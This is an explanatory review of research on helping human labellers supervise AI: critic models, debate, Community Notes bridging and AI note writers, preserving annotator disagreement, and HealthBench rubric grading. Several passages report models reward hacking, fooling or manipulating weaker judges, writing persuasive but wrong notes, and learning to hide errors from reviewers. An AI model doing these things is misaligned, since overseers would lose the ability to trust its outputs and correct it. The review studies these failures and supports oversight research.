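Models can also help labellers find errors they would otherwise miss. The simplest way is critique, in which a model lists an answer's flaws and the labeller reads the list before labelling the answer. In debate, two models argue for opposite answers and the labeller decides which one is right.

### A critic trained on planted bugs

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI trained to point out problems in programs. Training a critic requires knowing which criticisms are right, so the researchers had contractors plant the errors. A contractor added a subtle bug to a program, described it, and then ranked several critiques of the altered program. The researchers used these rankings to train a reward model, which they then used to train the critic. Without planted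 bugs, labellers agreed less about which critiques were better, and the resulting critics were much worse.

CriticGPT caught more planted bugs than human reviewers, who had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and spent about 50 minutes on each program. But it also reported nonexistent bugs and trivial problems more often than people did. Longer critiques identified more real bugs but also more false ones. Contractors who edited CriticGPT's critiques wrote more complete reviews than contractors working alone, with fewer nonexistent problems than in the model's own critiques.

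The researchers also ran CriticGPT on answers in ChatGPT's training data that a labeller had rated "flawless", most of which were not code. When it flagged a problem, a second person reviewed the answer with the critique, and substantially lowered the rating in 24% of cases. Second reviewers without critiques did so for only 6% of "flawless" answers. This comparison somewhat overstates CriticGPT's benefit, because the 24% covers only answers it had flagged, and some reviewers may have believed a mistaken critique. McAleese and colleagues didn't test whether the better labels produced a better model, because that would have been too expensive.

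### What to show a fact-checker

Labellers may trust the help too much. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a safety plan from Google DeepMind, warns that a labeller who is "spoon-fed" an answer with a persuasive explanation might always defer to it.

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested this on 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini. An AI fact-checker that searched the web matched the gold label on 87.7% of them, and individual labellers without help matched it on 75.1%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, it matched the gold label only 60.5% of the time, while a majority vote of labellers matched it 71.3% of the time.

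The researchers then gave separate groups of labellers different parts of the AI's work on these difficult sentences. Labellers without help were right 69.3% of the time. Search results and quoted evidence raised this to 73.3%, and didn't make labellers less accurate when the AI's verdict was wrong. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict helped more when the AI was right but made labellers less accurate when it was wrong, so there was no significant gain overall. Showing labellers a case for "accurate" beside a case for "inaccurate", as a simple form of debate, didn't help either, possibly because they ignored both.

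In the most accurate arrangement, the AI labelled the sentences it was confident about, and labellers who were shown evidence judged the rest. With a majority vote among those labellers, accuracy reached 91.3%. But the evidence helped less as labellers gained practice. In a later round, labellers from the same pool reached 82.7% on the full set without help. Evidence no longer improved their accuracy on the difficult sentences, and showing them the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence lowered it.

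### The assumption behind debate

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way to supervise models that have more knowledge than their labellers. Two models argue opposite sides and a labeller picks the winner, so each model is rewarded for exposing the other's mistakes. The proposal assumes that a lie is harder to defend than to expose. Training models to win debates should make them more truthful if this assumption holds, but it would teach them to lie well if a skilled liar can beat a truthful opponent.

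Early experiments on debate had mixed results, according to a review in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026). In 2022, short debates about stories didn't help labellers. In experiments in 2023 and 2024, debate clearly helped when the debaters could quote from a text that the labeller couldn't see. When everyone had the same information, debate was not consistently better than having the labeller answer the question directly.

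### Debating disputed claims about COVID-19

People often have strong opinions about the claims that fact-checkers handle, but rarely about the plot of an unfamiliar story. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested debate on claims about COVID-19. From 650 candidates, they selected 34 people with mainstream views on matters such as vaccines and masks, and 34 sceptics. The 121 claims, such as that home-made cloth masks block viral aerosols less well than surgical masks, had gold labels based on scientific papers.

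Participants first marked a claim as true or false and stated their confidence. They then had three rounds of discussion with GPT-4o, which took about 11 minutes, and answered again. In the debate condition, two copies of GPT-4o argued opposite sides, citing sources, and the participant could question either. In the other condition, known as consultancy, a single copy argued for a side chosen at random, so it defended the wrong answer about half the time. There were 448 sessions of each kind. This is how often participants were right before and after:

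| Participants | Debate | Consultancy | Debate's lead afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% | 10.1 points |
| Mainstream views | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% | 15.2 points |
| Sceptical views | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% | 4.7 points |

The last column shows debate's lead over consultancy, not how much debate improved accuracy. Debate made both groups about 7 points more accurate. Its lead was larger among people with mainstream views because consultancy made them less accurate, and its lead among sceptics was not statistically significant. The study therefore gives little reason to think that debate helps one group more than the other.

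Consultancy did the most damage when the consultant argued for the wrong answer against someone who had been right. People with mainstream views kept their correct answer in only 39.5% of these sessions, while sceptics kept theirs in 60.9%. Debate also improved calibration, the match between confidence and accuracy. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between stated confidence and the result (1 if right, 0 if wrong), so lower is better. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Participants scored 0.231 after debate, only slightly better than that, and 0.335 after consultancy.

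A consultant with a randomly assigned side is a weak baseline because, as Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) object in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, it may have to defend an answer it would not have chosen. The rise from 63.2% to 70.1% is more informative, but no group read the sources without the arguments, so the sources alone may explain some of the rise. Jain and colleagues' results suggest the same, although their debates had only one turn and allowed no questions.

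Rahman and colleagues also used model judges. After debates, GPT-4o's accuracy was 69.8%, about the same as the human participants'. When the researchers gave it a persona with a participant's background and COVID-19 beliefs, its accuracy was 78.5% if the debaters knew the persona and 77.3% if they didn't. The researchers suggest that such judges could help supervise advanced models. But a model judge may already know the answers to published scientific questions. Carro and colleagues explain the high accuracy of their own model judges this way, though prior knowledge doesn't explain why a persona would help.

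### Debate experiments in 2026

Carro and colleagues ran a larger study with 507 people, testing consultancy and several forms of debate. Claude Opus 4.5 argued about little-known scientific and technical subjects, and about half the participants began with a false general belief about their subject. In ordinary debates, participants' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy left it roughly unchanged (51.3% before, 48.8% after).

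The 16-point gain probably overstates what debate achieved. The questions had two options, so a group that starts at 41% will move towards 50% if debate merely makes people doubt their first answer and guess again. With fewer than a hundred people in each of these two groups, the 9-point difference between their final scores could be chance. Combining several people's answers, weighted by their confidence, gave a better result, with accuracy rising from 45.8% to 65.3%.

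Debate helped model judges less reliably. Without an assigned belief, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that was not quite statistically significant. Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives the judge missing information, and these models had already learned many of the facts.

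The assumption that truth has the advantage also looks doubtful when debaters use rhetorical tricks. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people judge debates about detective stories. They found that techniques such as padding and jargon moved verdicts 8.6 points towards the side using them, whether or not that side was right. The researchers had kept only manipulated debates that swayed at least one model, so the effect may be smaller in ordinary debates.

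### Training against a critic

The models in these experiments had not been trained to win over the judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a model to do so on difficult mathematics problems, with a weaker model as the judge. One copy of the model solved the problem and another criticised the solution. The judge then voted eight times on whether the solution was correct. The solver's reward was the share of votes in favour, and the critic's was the share against. The researchers used the answer key only to measure the results.

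Without a critic, the solver learned to fool the judge, and its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. The solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the reward came from the answer key. But the critic could also hack the judge. In early trials it won almost every time by writing very long critiques, so the researchers penalised critiques over a limit of 50 to 150 words. They acknowledge that the limit sometimes leaves too little room for a clear explanation.

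Elasky and colleagues found that a critic helped a weaker judge model in three of five pairings, on programming problems and logic puzzles. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's points instead of just summarising them. These conditions are tentative because they are based on only five pairings. A single critique gave most of the benefit, and further rounds of argument made no measurable difference. Both studies used problems where a critic can point to something checkable, such as an input that makes a program fail.

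### When reviewers share a blind spot

In many tasks, nothing is so easy to check. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) calls some of these "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", meaning that they have no clear criteria for success and that human judgement about them is systematically flawed. Recognising a bus in a photograph is fuzzy but easy to supervise, while deciding what a set of experiments implies about the safety of a new AI system is much harder to supervise. The team, which includes Irving, works at the UK AI Security Institute and is concerned that developers may rely on AI agents for this kind of safety research. Their argument also applies to other labels that depend on human approval.

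If reviewers tend to make the same mistake, their approval doesn't show that an answer is correct, and adding more reviewers won't help. Training on their approval also concentrates the remaining errors where reviewers miss them. Suppose a model makes 100 errors, 50 of an obvious kind that reviewers catch 90% of the time and 50 of a subtle kind that they catch 10% of the time. They catch 45 + 5 = 50 of them. Now suppose training removes 90% of the obvious errors and 10% of the subtle ones:

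| | Obvious errors | Subtle errors | Caught | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50 | 50 | 50 (50%) | 50 |
| After training | 5 | 45 | 9 (18%) | 41 |

Training still helps in this example, because fewer errors get past the reviewers. But a clean review is weaker evidence of sound work than one would expect from the drop in errors, because reviewers catch a much smaller share of the errors that remain. The number of missed errors would rise only if the model learned new ways to hide them, as the models that misled labellers in Wen and colleagues' experiment seem to have done.

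Another part of the argument concerns correlated evidence. Ten papers may each suggest that a new system is safe, but if all ten depend on the same mistaken assumption, they can all be wrong together. *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small model judges, gives a formula for the variance (the random spread) of a panel's combined error:

variance = (1/K) × ε(1 − ε) × [1 + (K − 1)ρ]

K is the number of judges, ε is how often each one is wrong, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If ρ is 0, ten judges reduce the variance to a tenth of one judge's. If ρ is 0.5, they reduce it only as much as about 1.8 independent judges would (10 / (1 + 9 × 0.5)), and no panel, however large, can reduce it more than two independent judges would. The study's best panel of three scored 89.61%, and the best single judge scored 89.55%.

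Debate works best on an argument in which every step must hold, because the opponent can attack the weakest step and the labeller only has to check that one. It is not designed for conclusions that depend on many overlapping pieces of evidence, where each piece may be sound but their combined weight exaggerated. An opponent could point out an assumption that several pieces share, but the labeller would still have to decide how much it matters, and the debaters can't point out a connection that neither has noticed.

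Bowkis and colleagues present an argument rather than an experiment, and their argument is less worrying where mistakes come to light later. Human researchers also share blind spots, which further research has often corrected. The authors accept this, but point out that developers may release a dangerous system before anyone discovers that the safety assessment was wrong. Most fact-checks leave more opportunity to correct mistakes. Kenton and colleagues' results also show that a critic can keep a model from learning to exploit a judge's weaknesses during training, at least in mathematics.

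### Easier tasks or better oversight

Bowkis and colleagues see two remaining routes. One is to train models on related tasks that people can judge reliably, in the hope that what they learn carries over to harder ones. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tested a simple version of this in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*. They estimated how difficult each question was from the past results of thousands of models, using the Bradley-Terry formula with a model's ability and a question's difficulty in place of the two answers' scores. They divided each of six sets of questions into ten levels of difficulty, fine-tuned models on one level at a time and tested them on the others. The benefit shrank as the gap in difficulty grew, and training on a distant level sometimes left a model worse than before.

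Kordi and colleagues cite a more encouraging 2024 study, in which training on easy questions prepared models for hard ones almost as well as training on hard questions did. They suspect that the findings conflict partly because many researchers judged difficulty by human standards, which had little to do with what was hard for models. This complicates the plan, because developers would choose training tasks that are easy for people to judge.

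All these questions had answer keys, so the researchers could measure how much carried over. Nobody can measure this on a fuzzy task that is hard to supervise, so developers would need either a theory good enough to predict what carries over or a better way to evaluate the hard task, which is the second route.

Methods for better oversight usually divide a hard task into parts that people can judge more reliably. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) proposes that models cooperate to reduce a disagreement to simpler points that a weaker judge can check. Some of the parts will still require judgement, and someone must combine the answers. Bowkis and colleagues recommend testing such methods on questions that experts can answer but other people can't. Non-experts would answer them with AI help, and researchers would compare their answers with the experts'.

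## Combining ratings from people who disagree: Community Notes

Critiques and debates may make individual labellers more accurate, but labellers will still disagree, and most datasets resolve these disagreements by majority vote. This works badly when people disagree along political lines, because the result then depends on which side has more labellers. Community Notes, the fact-checking programme on X (formerly Twitter), instead relies on agreement between people who usually disagree.

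Twitter started Community Notes in January 2021 under the name Birdwatch. Volunteers write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers, the raters, mark each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. At first a note needed 84% of its ratings to be helpful, which left the programme open to manipulation by organised groups. *Birdwatch* (Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues, 2022) describes the formula that replaced this rule.

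### How the formula treats two camps

The formula predicts what rating a person will give a note, counting "helpful" as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0:

predicted rating = μ + rater term + note term + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

Here μ is an overall average, and the rater term measures how generous that rater usually is. The two viewpoints are positive or negative numbers. Their product is positive when the signs match, so it reflects people's tendency to favor notes that suit their own side. The note term is the approval that remains after accounting for the other terms. X publishes a note if its note term is at least 0.40 and it meets some further conditions.

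The program infers each person's viewpoint from the ratings alone. It adjusts all the numbers together until its predictions fit the ratings as well as possible, and people who like the same notes end up with similar viewpoints. Li and Bakker (2026) report in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* that these viewpoints closely follow politics, with left-leaning raters on the negative side.

Suppose there are two camps, with viewpoints of −1 (left) and +1 (right), that all rater terms are 0, and that μ is 0.3. A hundred people rate each of two notes:

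| | "Helpful" from the left | "Helpful" from the right | Overall | Note's viewpoint | Note term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 90 of 90 | 0 of 10 | 90% | −0.5 | 0.20 |
| Note B | 45 of 60 | 30 of 40 | 75% | 0 | 0.45 |

For note A, the formula has to predict 1 for the left and 0 for the right:

0.3 + note term − note's viewpoint = 1

0.3 + note term + note's viewpoint = 0

Adding the two lines gives a note term of 0.2, which makes the viewpoint −0.5. Note B gets the same average from both camps, so its viewpoint is 0 and its note term is 0.75 − 0.3 = 0.45. The old 84% rule would have published note A and held back note B, while the formula does the reverse. Ten people on the right can outweigh ninety on the left because their ratings are the only evidence of what their camp thinks.

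The real calculation also penalises large numbers, and it penalises note terms five times as heavily as viewpoints. These penalties matter when only one camp has rated a note. If nobody on the right had rated note A, the left's extra approval of 0.7 could mean that the note was good or that it was partisan. The penalties assign about five-sixths of the 0.7 to the viewpoint, leaving a note term of about 0.12.

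The penalty also holds back notes with few ratings. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, calculates that it works like adding about nine imaginary ratings that say nothing in the note's favour:

final note term = unpenalised note term × k / (k + 9)

where k is the number of real ratings. Note B would score only 0.31 after 20 ratings and would need 72 to reach 0.40.

### Accuracy, reach and delay

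Wojcik and colleagues tested the formula by showing people misleading posts with or without notes. In a December 2021 survey, notes chosen by the formula made people 41% less likely to agree with the post, compared with 22% for notes chosen by the 84% rule. The researchers had used that survey to pick the best of several ranking methods, which tends to overstate the winner's effect. In a new survey in April 2022, the formula's notes reduced agreement by about 26%.

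Evidence that the notes are true is encouraging but narrow. In *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), who run the programme at X, cite a study that found 97% of notes about COVID-19 and vaccines entirely accurate. Vaccines have plenty of authoritative sources, so the figure may not hold for claims about, say, a war in progress. On common subjects of misinformation, volunteers also tend to build on professional fact-checks, which fewer organisations now produce.

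Most notes never appear. Laprevotte puts the published share at 9% on X and 6% at Meta, and says that notes on X appear an average of 26 hours after the post. Historically, about 80% of a post's engagement was over by the time its note became visible. Notes do have an effect once they are visible, and in one study that Miller and colleagues cite, reposts fell by 46%.

Many unpublished notes lack only enough ratings. Laprevotte examined about 530,000 notes that met every requirement except the 0.40 threshold, and found that a third of them would pass if they kept receiving ratings like those they already had. But among the older notes in that third, 69% received no further ratings from established raters after three days. Laprevotte proposes publishing a note once it has stronger support and weaker opposition than several notes X has already published. Applied to past ratings, this rule would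 have added about 36,000 notes. In the same data, a sample of raters had graded these notes about as highly as the notes that only X's system published.

### Agreement across camps is not truth

Note A might be true. The formula doesn't distinguish a partisan note from a correct one that half the raters don't want to hear, and a falsehood that both camps believe can pass. This kind of rule is usually called bridging. Raters have nothing to rate if nobody writes a note about a claim, so bridging doesn't correct bias by omission either, as *Community Notes* (2025), a study of the programme across languages, points out.

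This drawback mostly affects divisive subjects. The R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes*, a think tank's analysis of about 424,000 notes from September 2025 to March 2026, found that X published 8.9% of all notes written by people but only 5.7% of their political ones. One of X's filters blocks notes whose early support comes from one side, even when most of the ratings are favourable. Laprevotte cites simulations in which a coordinated minority of 5% to 20% of raters could exploit this strictness to suppress helpful notes.

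According to *Two Fault Lines* (2026), the formula also gives each person only one viewpoint number, and X still defends this choice as a way to avoid reading too much into the data. A dispute that doesn't follow the main political divide could therefore look like ordinary disagreement about quality.

Defenders reply that a correction is useful only if readers believe it. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (Li, De and colleagues, 2025) argues that large parts of the public distrust professional fact-checkers, and that people trust the notes because a varied group of raters approved them. The early surveys lend this some support, since the notes changed the minds of Democrats and Republicans about equally. Wojcik and colleagues also accepted from the start that they would miss good notes to avoid publishing bad ones.

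This policy is sensible for deciding which notes to show under a post, but it causes more trouble when a developer wants training labels. X gives the status "needs more ratings" both to notes that hardly anyone saw and to notes that one camp liked and the other rejected. A developer who treated all of these as bad examples would teach a model that true but unwelcome corrections are mistakes.

### Training models on the ratings

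Li and colleagues, several of whom work at X, proposed that models write notes while people continue to decide which ones appear. They also proposed using the ratings to train the models, a method they called reinforcement learning from community feedback. A reward model would predict how several kinds of rater would judge a new note. The system would combine these predictions into an expected note term, which would serve as the writing model's reward. Unlike ordinary preference training, which rewards answers that a majority likes, this method would favour notes that both camps accept.

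Researchers had already tested a related method for choosing notes, called Supernotes, though not on X. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025) describes the method. A model reads the existing notes on a post and writes several new ones, and a simulated jury of varied raters picks the best. People rated the chosen notes as significantly more helpful than the best human-written notes.

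Li and colleagues warn of "helpfulness hacking", in which a model learns to write persuasive, neutral-sounding notes that are wrong. They also worry that notes will converge on a bland style that offends nobody, so they suggest rewarding some novelty as well. Another concern is swamping the volunteers, and they suggest that two models could debate a note's merits to help raters find its flaws.

X admitted the first AI writer in September 2025. Developers must pass automatic checks on 50 trial notes before raters see their work. After that, their daily limit depends on their hit rate, which is the number of published notes minus the number rejected, divided by the total number counted. A hit rate of 10% allows 50 notes a day, and 20% allows 500. Undecided notes with at least ten ratings lower the rate, so the formula penalizes writers for correcting claims on which the camps will disagree.

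### What the AI writers achieved

Li and Bakker ran an AI note writer from November 2025 to January 2026. They gave its models instructions but did not train them on ratings. They compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. Raters on the left, on the right and in the middle all marked the AI notes as helpful more often. But X published a smaller share of the AI notes (13.1% against 18.0%), mainly because the AI notes arrived later and collected fewer ratings. When the researchers recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored higher than the human notes (0.21 against 0.18).

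Raters' reasons are more informative than their scores. They praised the AI notes for better sources and more neutral language. But among ratings that found fault with a note, about the same share called it incorrect (24.0% for AI notes and 22.6% for human notes). "Note not needed" was a much more common complaint about the AI notes (36.6% against 25.7%), often because the AI writer had taken a joke or an opinion literally. The R Street Institute found the same weakness across all AI writers. One note correctly explained where a meme character came from, but the post was only making a joke and didn't need a correction.

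Across the R Street Institute's seven months of data, X published 18.0% of AI notes, about twice the human rate. The gap was wider on political subjects, with 15.8% of AI notes published against 5.7% of human notes, so careful wording can get both sides to accept some divisive corrections. But AI writers choose which posts to write notes on, and may have picked easier political claims.

The share of published notes written by AI accounts grew quickly. According to an early count in Columbia Journalism Review, eight AI accounts wrote 5% to 10% of the notes visible each day. By May 2026, eight AI contributors were writing 50.3% of them, according to the news site Indicator. Indicator objected that a programme meant to broaden the range of voices now depended on a handful of bot operators. Keith Coleman, a vice-president of product at X, told Indicator that people clearly valued the notes.

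X itself runs the largest AI writer, which puts much of the 2025 proposal into practice. Miller and colleagues describe two writing models, an ordinary version of Grok and one trained further on what raters had found helpful. Other models trained on past ratings select posts to write notes for, reject weak drafts, and delete notes that get poor early ratings, sometimes after only three. In June 2026 this system produced 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of published ones, while using 22% of raters' work. The number of notes published each day, by people and AI together, rose by 86% between September 2025 and September 2026.

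That is a large practical success. People still contribute a good deal, since 30% of the posts with a published note had no AI proposal. How much the training contributed is unclear. Miller and colleagues acknowledge that they compared writing techniques only to a limited extent, so the gain could come mostly from choosing posts well and discarding weak drafts. They also measured success by raters' approval, which helpfulness hacking would increase.

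### The case for keeping disagreement

Community Notes uses disagreement among raters to reach its decision, then publishes only the result. The original version also dropped raters whose early votes matched the eventual outcome less than two-thirds of the time. Some researchers think labels should preserve the disagreement.

Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* that a majority vote hides why people disagreed. They had five language models label answers about drugs, weapons and banned substances as safe or unsafe. Every pair of models gave conflicting labels on 10% to 20% of the examples. If half the answers were unsafe, that would correspond to a kappa between 0.6 and 0.8. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may agree more often. However, earlier research found that people disagree more than models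 do on such tasks.

The researchers then studied 350 conversations that 123 people had each labelled. They fitted a simple set of rules to each person's labels and compared it with rules fitted to experts' labels. The differences had three kinds of cause:

- **Mistakes about the task.** Some people marked a conversation as unsafe because the user had said something harmful, although the instructions asked only about the model's reply.
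- **Unclear instructions.** Some thought a reply was unsafe if it changed the subject instead of refusing, and the guidelines didn't settle the point.
- **Different values.** When a user insisted that the Earth was flat, the model replied kindly and moved on to Mount Everest. Millennials tended to call this unsafe, while older people were more likely to accept it.

Better training of labellers would fix the mistakes, and clearer instructions would fix some of the ambiguity, but neither would remove differences in values. A majority vote discards the smaller group's view. Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025) argue in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* that this variety of views is worth preserving for its own sake (*Selbstzweck* is German for an end in itself). They cite an analysis of two preference datasets in which labellers disagreed on more than 30% of examples, and error explained fewer than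 a quarter of those disagreements.

The simplest way to preserve disagreement is to publish every labeller's label instead of the average, as the preference dataset HelpSteer2 now does. Developers can then train on the full spread of labels, as AmbiFC did, or build a reward model that represents several groups. Xu and colleagues also recommend recruiting labellers who resemble the population the model will serve, and asking for ratings as well as choices between pairs, because a forced choice doesn't show how close the decision was.

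A model judge can also use the spread of human ratings. In *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction* (2026), researchers gave a judge examples with the scores and reasons of all five human raters. But they tested the judge by comparing its scores with the average of the five, so a judge that ignored the disagreement could still have done well.

### One answer from many labels

Someone who asks a question usually gets one answer. If 60% of labellers prefer a blunt reply and 40% a gentle one, a model that matched those shares would be blunt with a random 60% of users, which serves neither group. Xu and colleagues suggest following the courts, which issue one binding majority ruling and record the dissenting opinions with it. A model could likewise give its main answer and explain who would disagree and why.

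Preserving disagreement works well for questions about policy or taste. It is riskier for facts, where the dissent may just be an error. A model that reported every minority view on vaccines, for example, would be less accurate. Xu and colleagues accept that telling errors from legitimate differences remains hard in practice, and even professional fact-checkers often disagree about half-truths.

Sometimes a model can't include a dissenting opinion because it must either answer a request or refuse it. Oesterling and colleagues suggest adding each under-represented group's rules to the majority's, so that an answer counts as unsafe if any group objects. But in their method a rule can only make an answer look less safe, so each added group would make the model refuse more. People who thought the majority was already too cautious could not add rules that made the model refuse less.

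## Grading with rubrics written by experts: HealthBench

Labellers who disagree about a whole answer may still agree about its parts. Two doctors might disagree about whether a chatbot gave a parent good advice, but agree that it listed the warning signs and never asked the child's age. Rubrics make use of this agreement. A rubric is a written list of criteria, usually with points, and a grader decides separately whether an answer meets each one.

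OpenAI's HealthBench (2025) grades medical advice this way. It contains 5,000 conversations about health and about 48,000 criteria, which physicians wrote.

### From one verdict to a dozen small ones

Most of the criteria apply to a single conversation. Each describes something a good reply should contain or avoid, and carries points. Another 34, called consensus criteria, apply to many conversations. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used HealthBench to grade Google's AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries shown with search results. The typical summary was graded on 12 criteria, and about 30% of the criteria described content to avoid.

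A model judge, GPT-4.1, does the grading. It reads the conversation, the answer and one criterion, and decides whether the answer meets that criterion. Each criterion gets a separate request. Content to avoid carries negative points, and the score is a simple fraction:

score = points earned / highest total possible

A question from a similar collection, described in *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025), shows how the points combine. It asks how much sodium bicarbonate a 65 kg man with dangerously acidic blood should receive in the first four hours. The standard formula gives a total of 780 mEq (milliequivalents, a unit for dissolved salts), but correcting the acidity too fast is risky, so the reference answer is to start with about 150. The table applies four of the rubric's seven criteria to two imaginary answers. The first gives all 780 mEq at once, while the second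 starts with 150 and explains why, but leaves out the formula.

| Criterion | Points | Full-dose answer | Cautious answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the right formula | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Recommends about 150 mEq in the first four hours | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Explains why the first dose is only part of the total | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Recommends the full total without mentioning the risks | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Score | out of 14 | 4/14 ≈ 0.29 | 9/14 ≈ 0.64 |

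The better answer scores much higher. But an answer that declined to name a dose would score 0, less than the answer recommending five times the right amount. A model trained on these points would learn that a dangerous dose is better than none. A penalty of 6 instead of 1 would reverse that order, but somebody has to choose that number. *GAPS* (2025), which describes a rival medical benchmark, criticises HealthBench for having people set points by hand without explaining why one item matters more than another, and for not tying its criteria to the strength of the medical evidence. GAPS instead generates its criteria automatically from clinical guidelines.

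Long answers also have an advantage, because they cover more points and so meet more criteria. *InclusionMed* (2026) explains that HealthBench Professional, a related benchmark, adjusts each score for length.

### How far physicians and model judges agree

To test the judge, OpenAI collected 60,896 physician labels on whether particular answers met particular consensus criteria, with two to five physicians labelling each case. The measure of agreement was macro F1. F1 for the label "met" is high when a grader gives that label to most of the answers that physicians gave it to, and to few others. Macro F1 averages this with the same figure for "not met", so a grader can't do well just by always choosing the commoner label. If two graders say "met" equally often, it converts directly to kappa:

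kappa = 2 × macro F1 − 1

The first two rows below come from *MeditronFO* (2026), a paper on medical language models, and the third comes from *Does the Citation Matter?*. The kappas are approximate.

| Grader compared with physicians | Macro F1 | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Another physician | 0.672 | 0.34 |
| Gemma-4-31B, an open Google model | 0.698 | 0.40 |
| GPT-4.1, HealthBench's own judge | 0.709 | 0.42 |

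The model judges agreed with physicians slightly more than physicians agreed with one another, but agreement is low in every row, well under the usual threshold of 0.67. Even when an answer is divided into criteria, experts still disagree about questions such as whether a reply was cautious enough.

These figures also cover only the consensus criteria, which made up about 15% of the criteria applied to Google's summaries. MeditronFO found that Gemma judged the conversation-specific criteria more leniently than GPT-4.1 did. Gemma gave one model a score 6.9 points higher than OpenAI had published for the full benchmark, and 11.6 points higher on the hard part. Scores from different judges are therefore not comparable.

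Agreement can be much higher than this. *ClinConsensus* (2026) describes a Chinese medical benchmark whose judge reached an average macro F1 of 0.826 against two groups of physicians, on 82,500 decisions per group. That corresponds to a kappa of about 0.65. The criteria, the physicians and the judge were all different, so it isn't clear which of them explains the higher agreement.

Models still had plenty of room to improve on HealthBench in 2025. On its 1,000 hard conversations, GPT-5 scored between 0.40 and 0.46 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.19, according to *DR. INFO at the Point of Care* (2026). DR. INFO, a medical assistant that looks up curated sources before answering, scored 0.68. Newer models probably score higher than GPT-5.

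### Turning a rubric into a reward

Unlike a fact-checker's verdict, a rubric can also grade new answers a model writes during reinforcement learning. An expert writes the criteria once, and a model judge applies them to every answer.

Gunjal and colleagues, at the data company Scale AI, tried this on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. For each of about 20,000 medical questions, they had a larger model turn a reference answer into a list of criteria, 7.5 on average. Qwen then wrote 16 answers to each question, and GPT-4o mini judged them. The researchers tested two ways of grading. In one, the judge checked each criterion and a program added up the weights of those the answer met. In the other, the judge used the whole list to give the answer a single mark from 1 to 10. The single mark worked better overall, and the researchers suggest that fixed weights can be brittle. The resulting model scored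 up to 31% higher on HealthBench, in relative terms, than a model trained on marks from a judge without a rubric.

Because HealthBench comes with physicians' criteria, the researchers could also compare them with machine-written ones. They trained on 3,500 of its conversations and tested on 1,000 others:

| Training signal | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge's overall mark | 23.9% |
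| Judge's overall mark, with a reference answer to compare | 31.7% |
| Machine-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Physicians' rubric | 34.8% |
| Machine-written rubric, based on a reference answer | 35.9% |

Criteria written by physicians did no better than criteria written by a model, even though the test used physicians' criteria. But the model needed a good reference answer to write them. Without one, its rubric was barely more useful than a reference answer alone. So expert knowledge still mattered, and experts could supply it as well with a reference answer as with a list of criteria.

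GPT-4o mini graded the answers in both training and the final test, so some of the gain may come from learning to write what this judge scores highly. The medical results can't rule this out, but a related experiment is somewhat reassuring. Models trained with science rubrics improved by up to 7%, again in relative terms, on GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions with known answers.

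Rubrics can also supplement an answer key. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of the field, cites work in which combining verifiable rewards for problems with definite answers and rubric rewards for open-ended ones worked better than using either alone. In mathematics, a rubric can penalise a faulty step even when the final answer is right.

### When judges prefer machine-written prose

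Heavier training exposes a weakness in how rubrics score the best answers. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) traced reward hacking to rewards that don't distinguish excellent answers from merely great ones. A checklist is prone to this because all answers that meet every criterion should get the same score. If the judge still scores them differently, the differences come from its mistakes, which the model will learn to exploit.

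*Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, found a consistent mistake of this kind. Model judges preferred machine-written sections of scientific papers to the experts' originals in 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons, depending on which model wrote and which judged. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 each served as both writer and judge. *A Potential Solution to AI Slop* (Novaknown, 2026) describes the method. The researchers removed a section, such as the abstract or the introduction, from a published computer science paper and had a model write a replacement of about the same length. The judge saw each pair in both orders, so neither length nor position explains the result.

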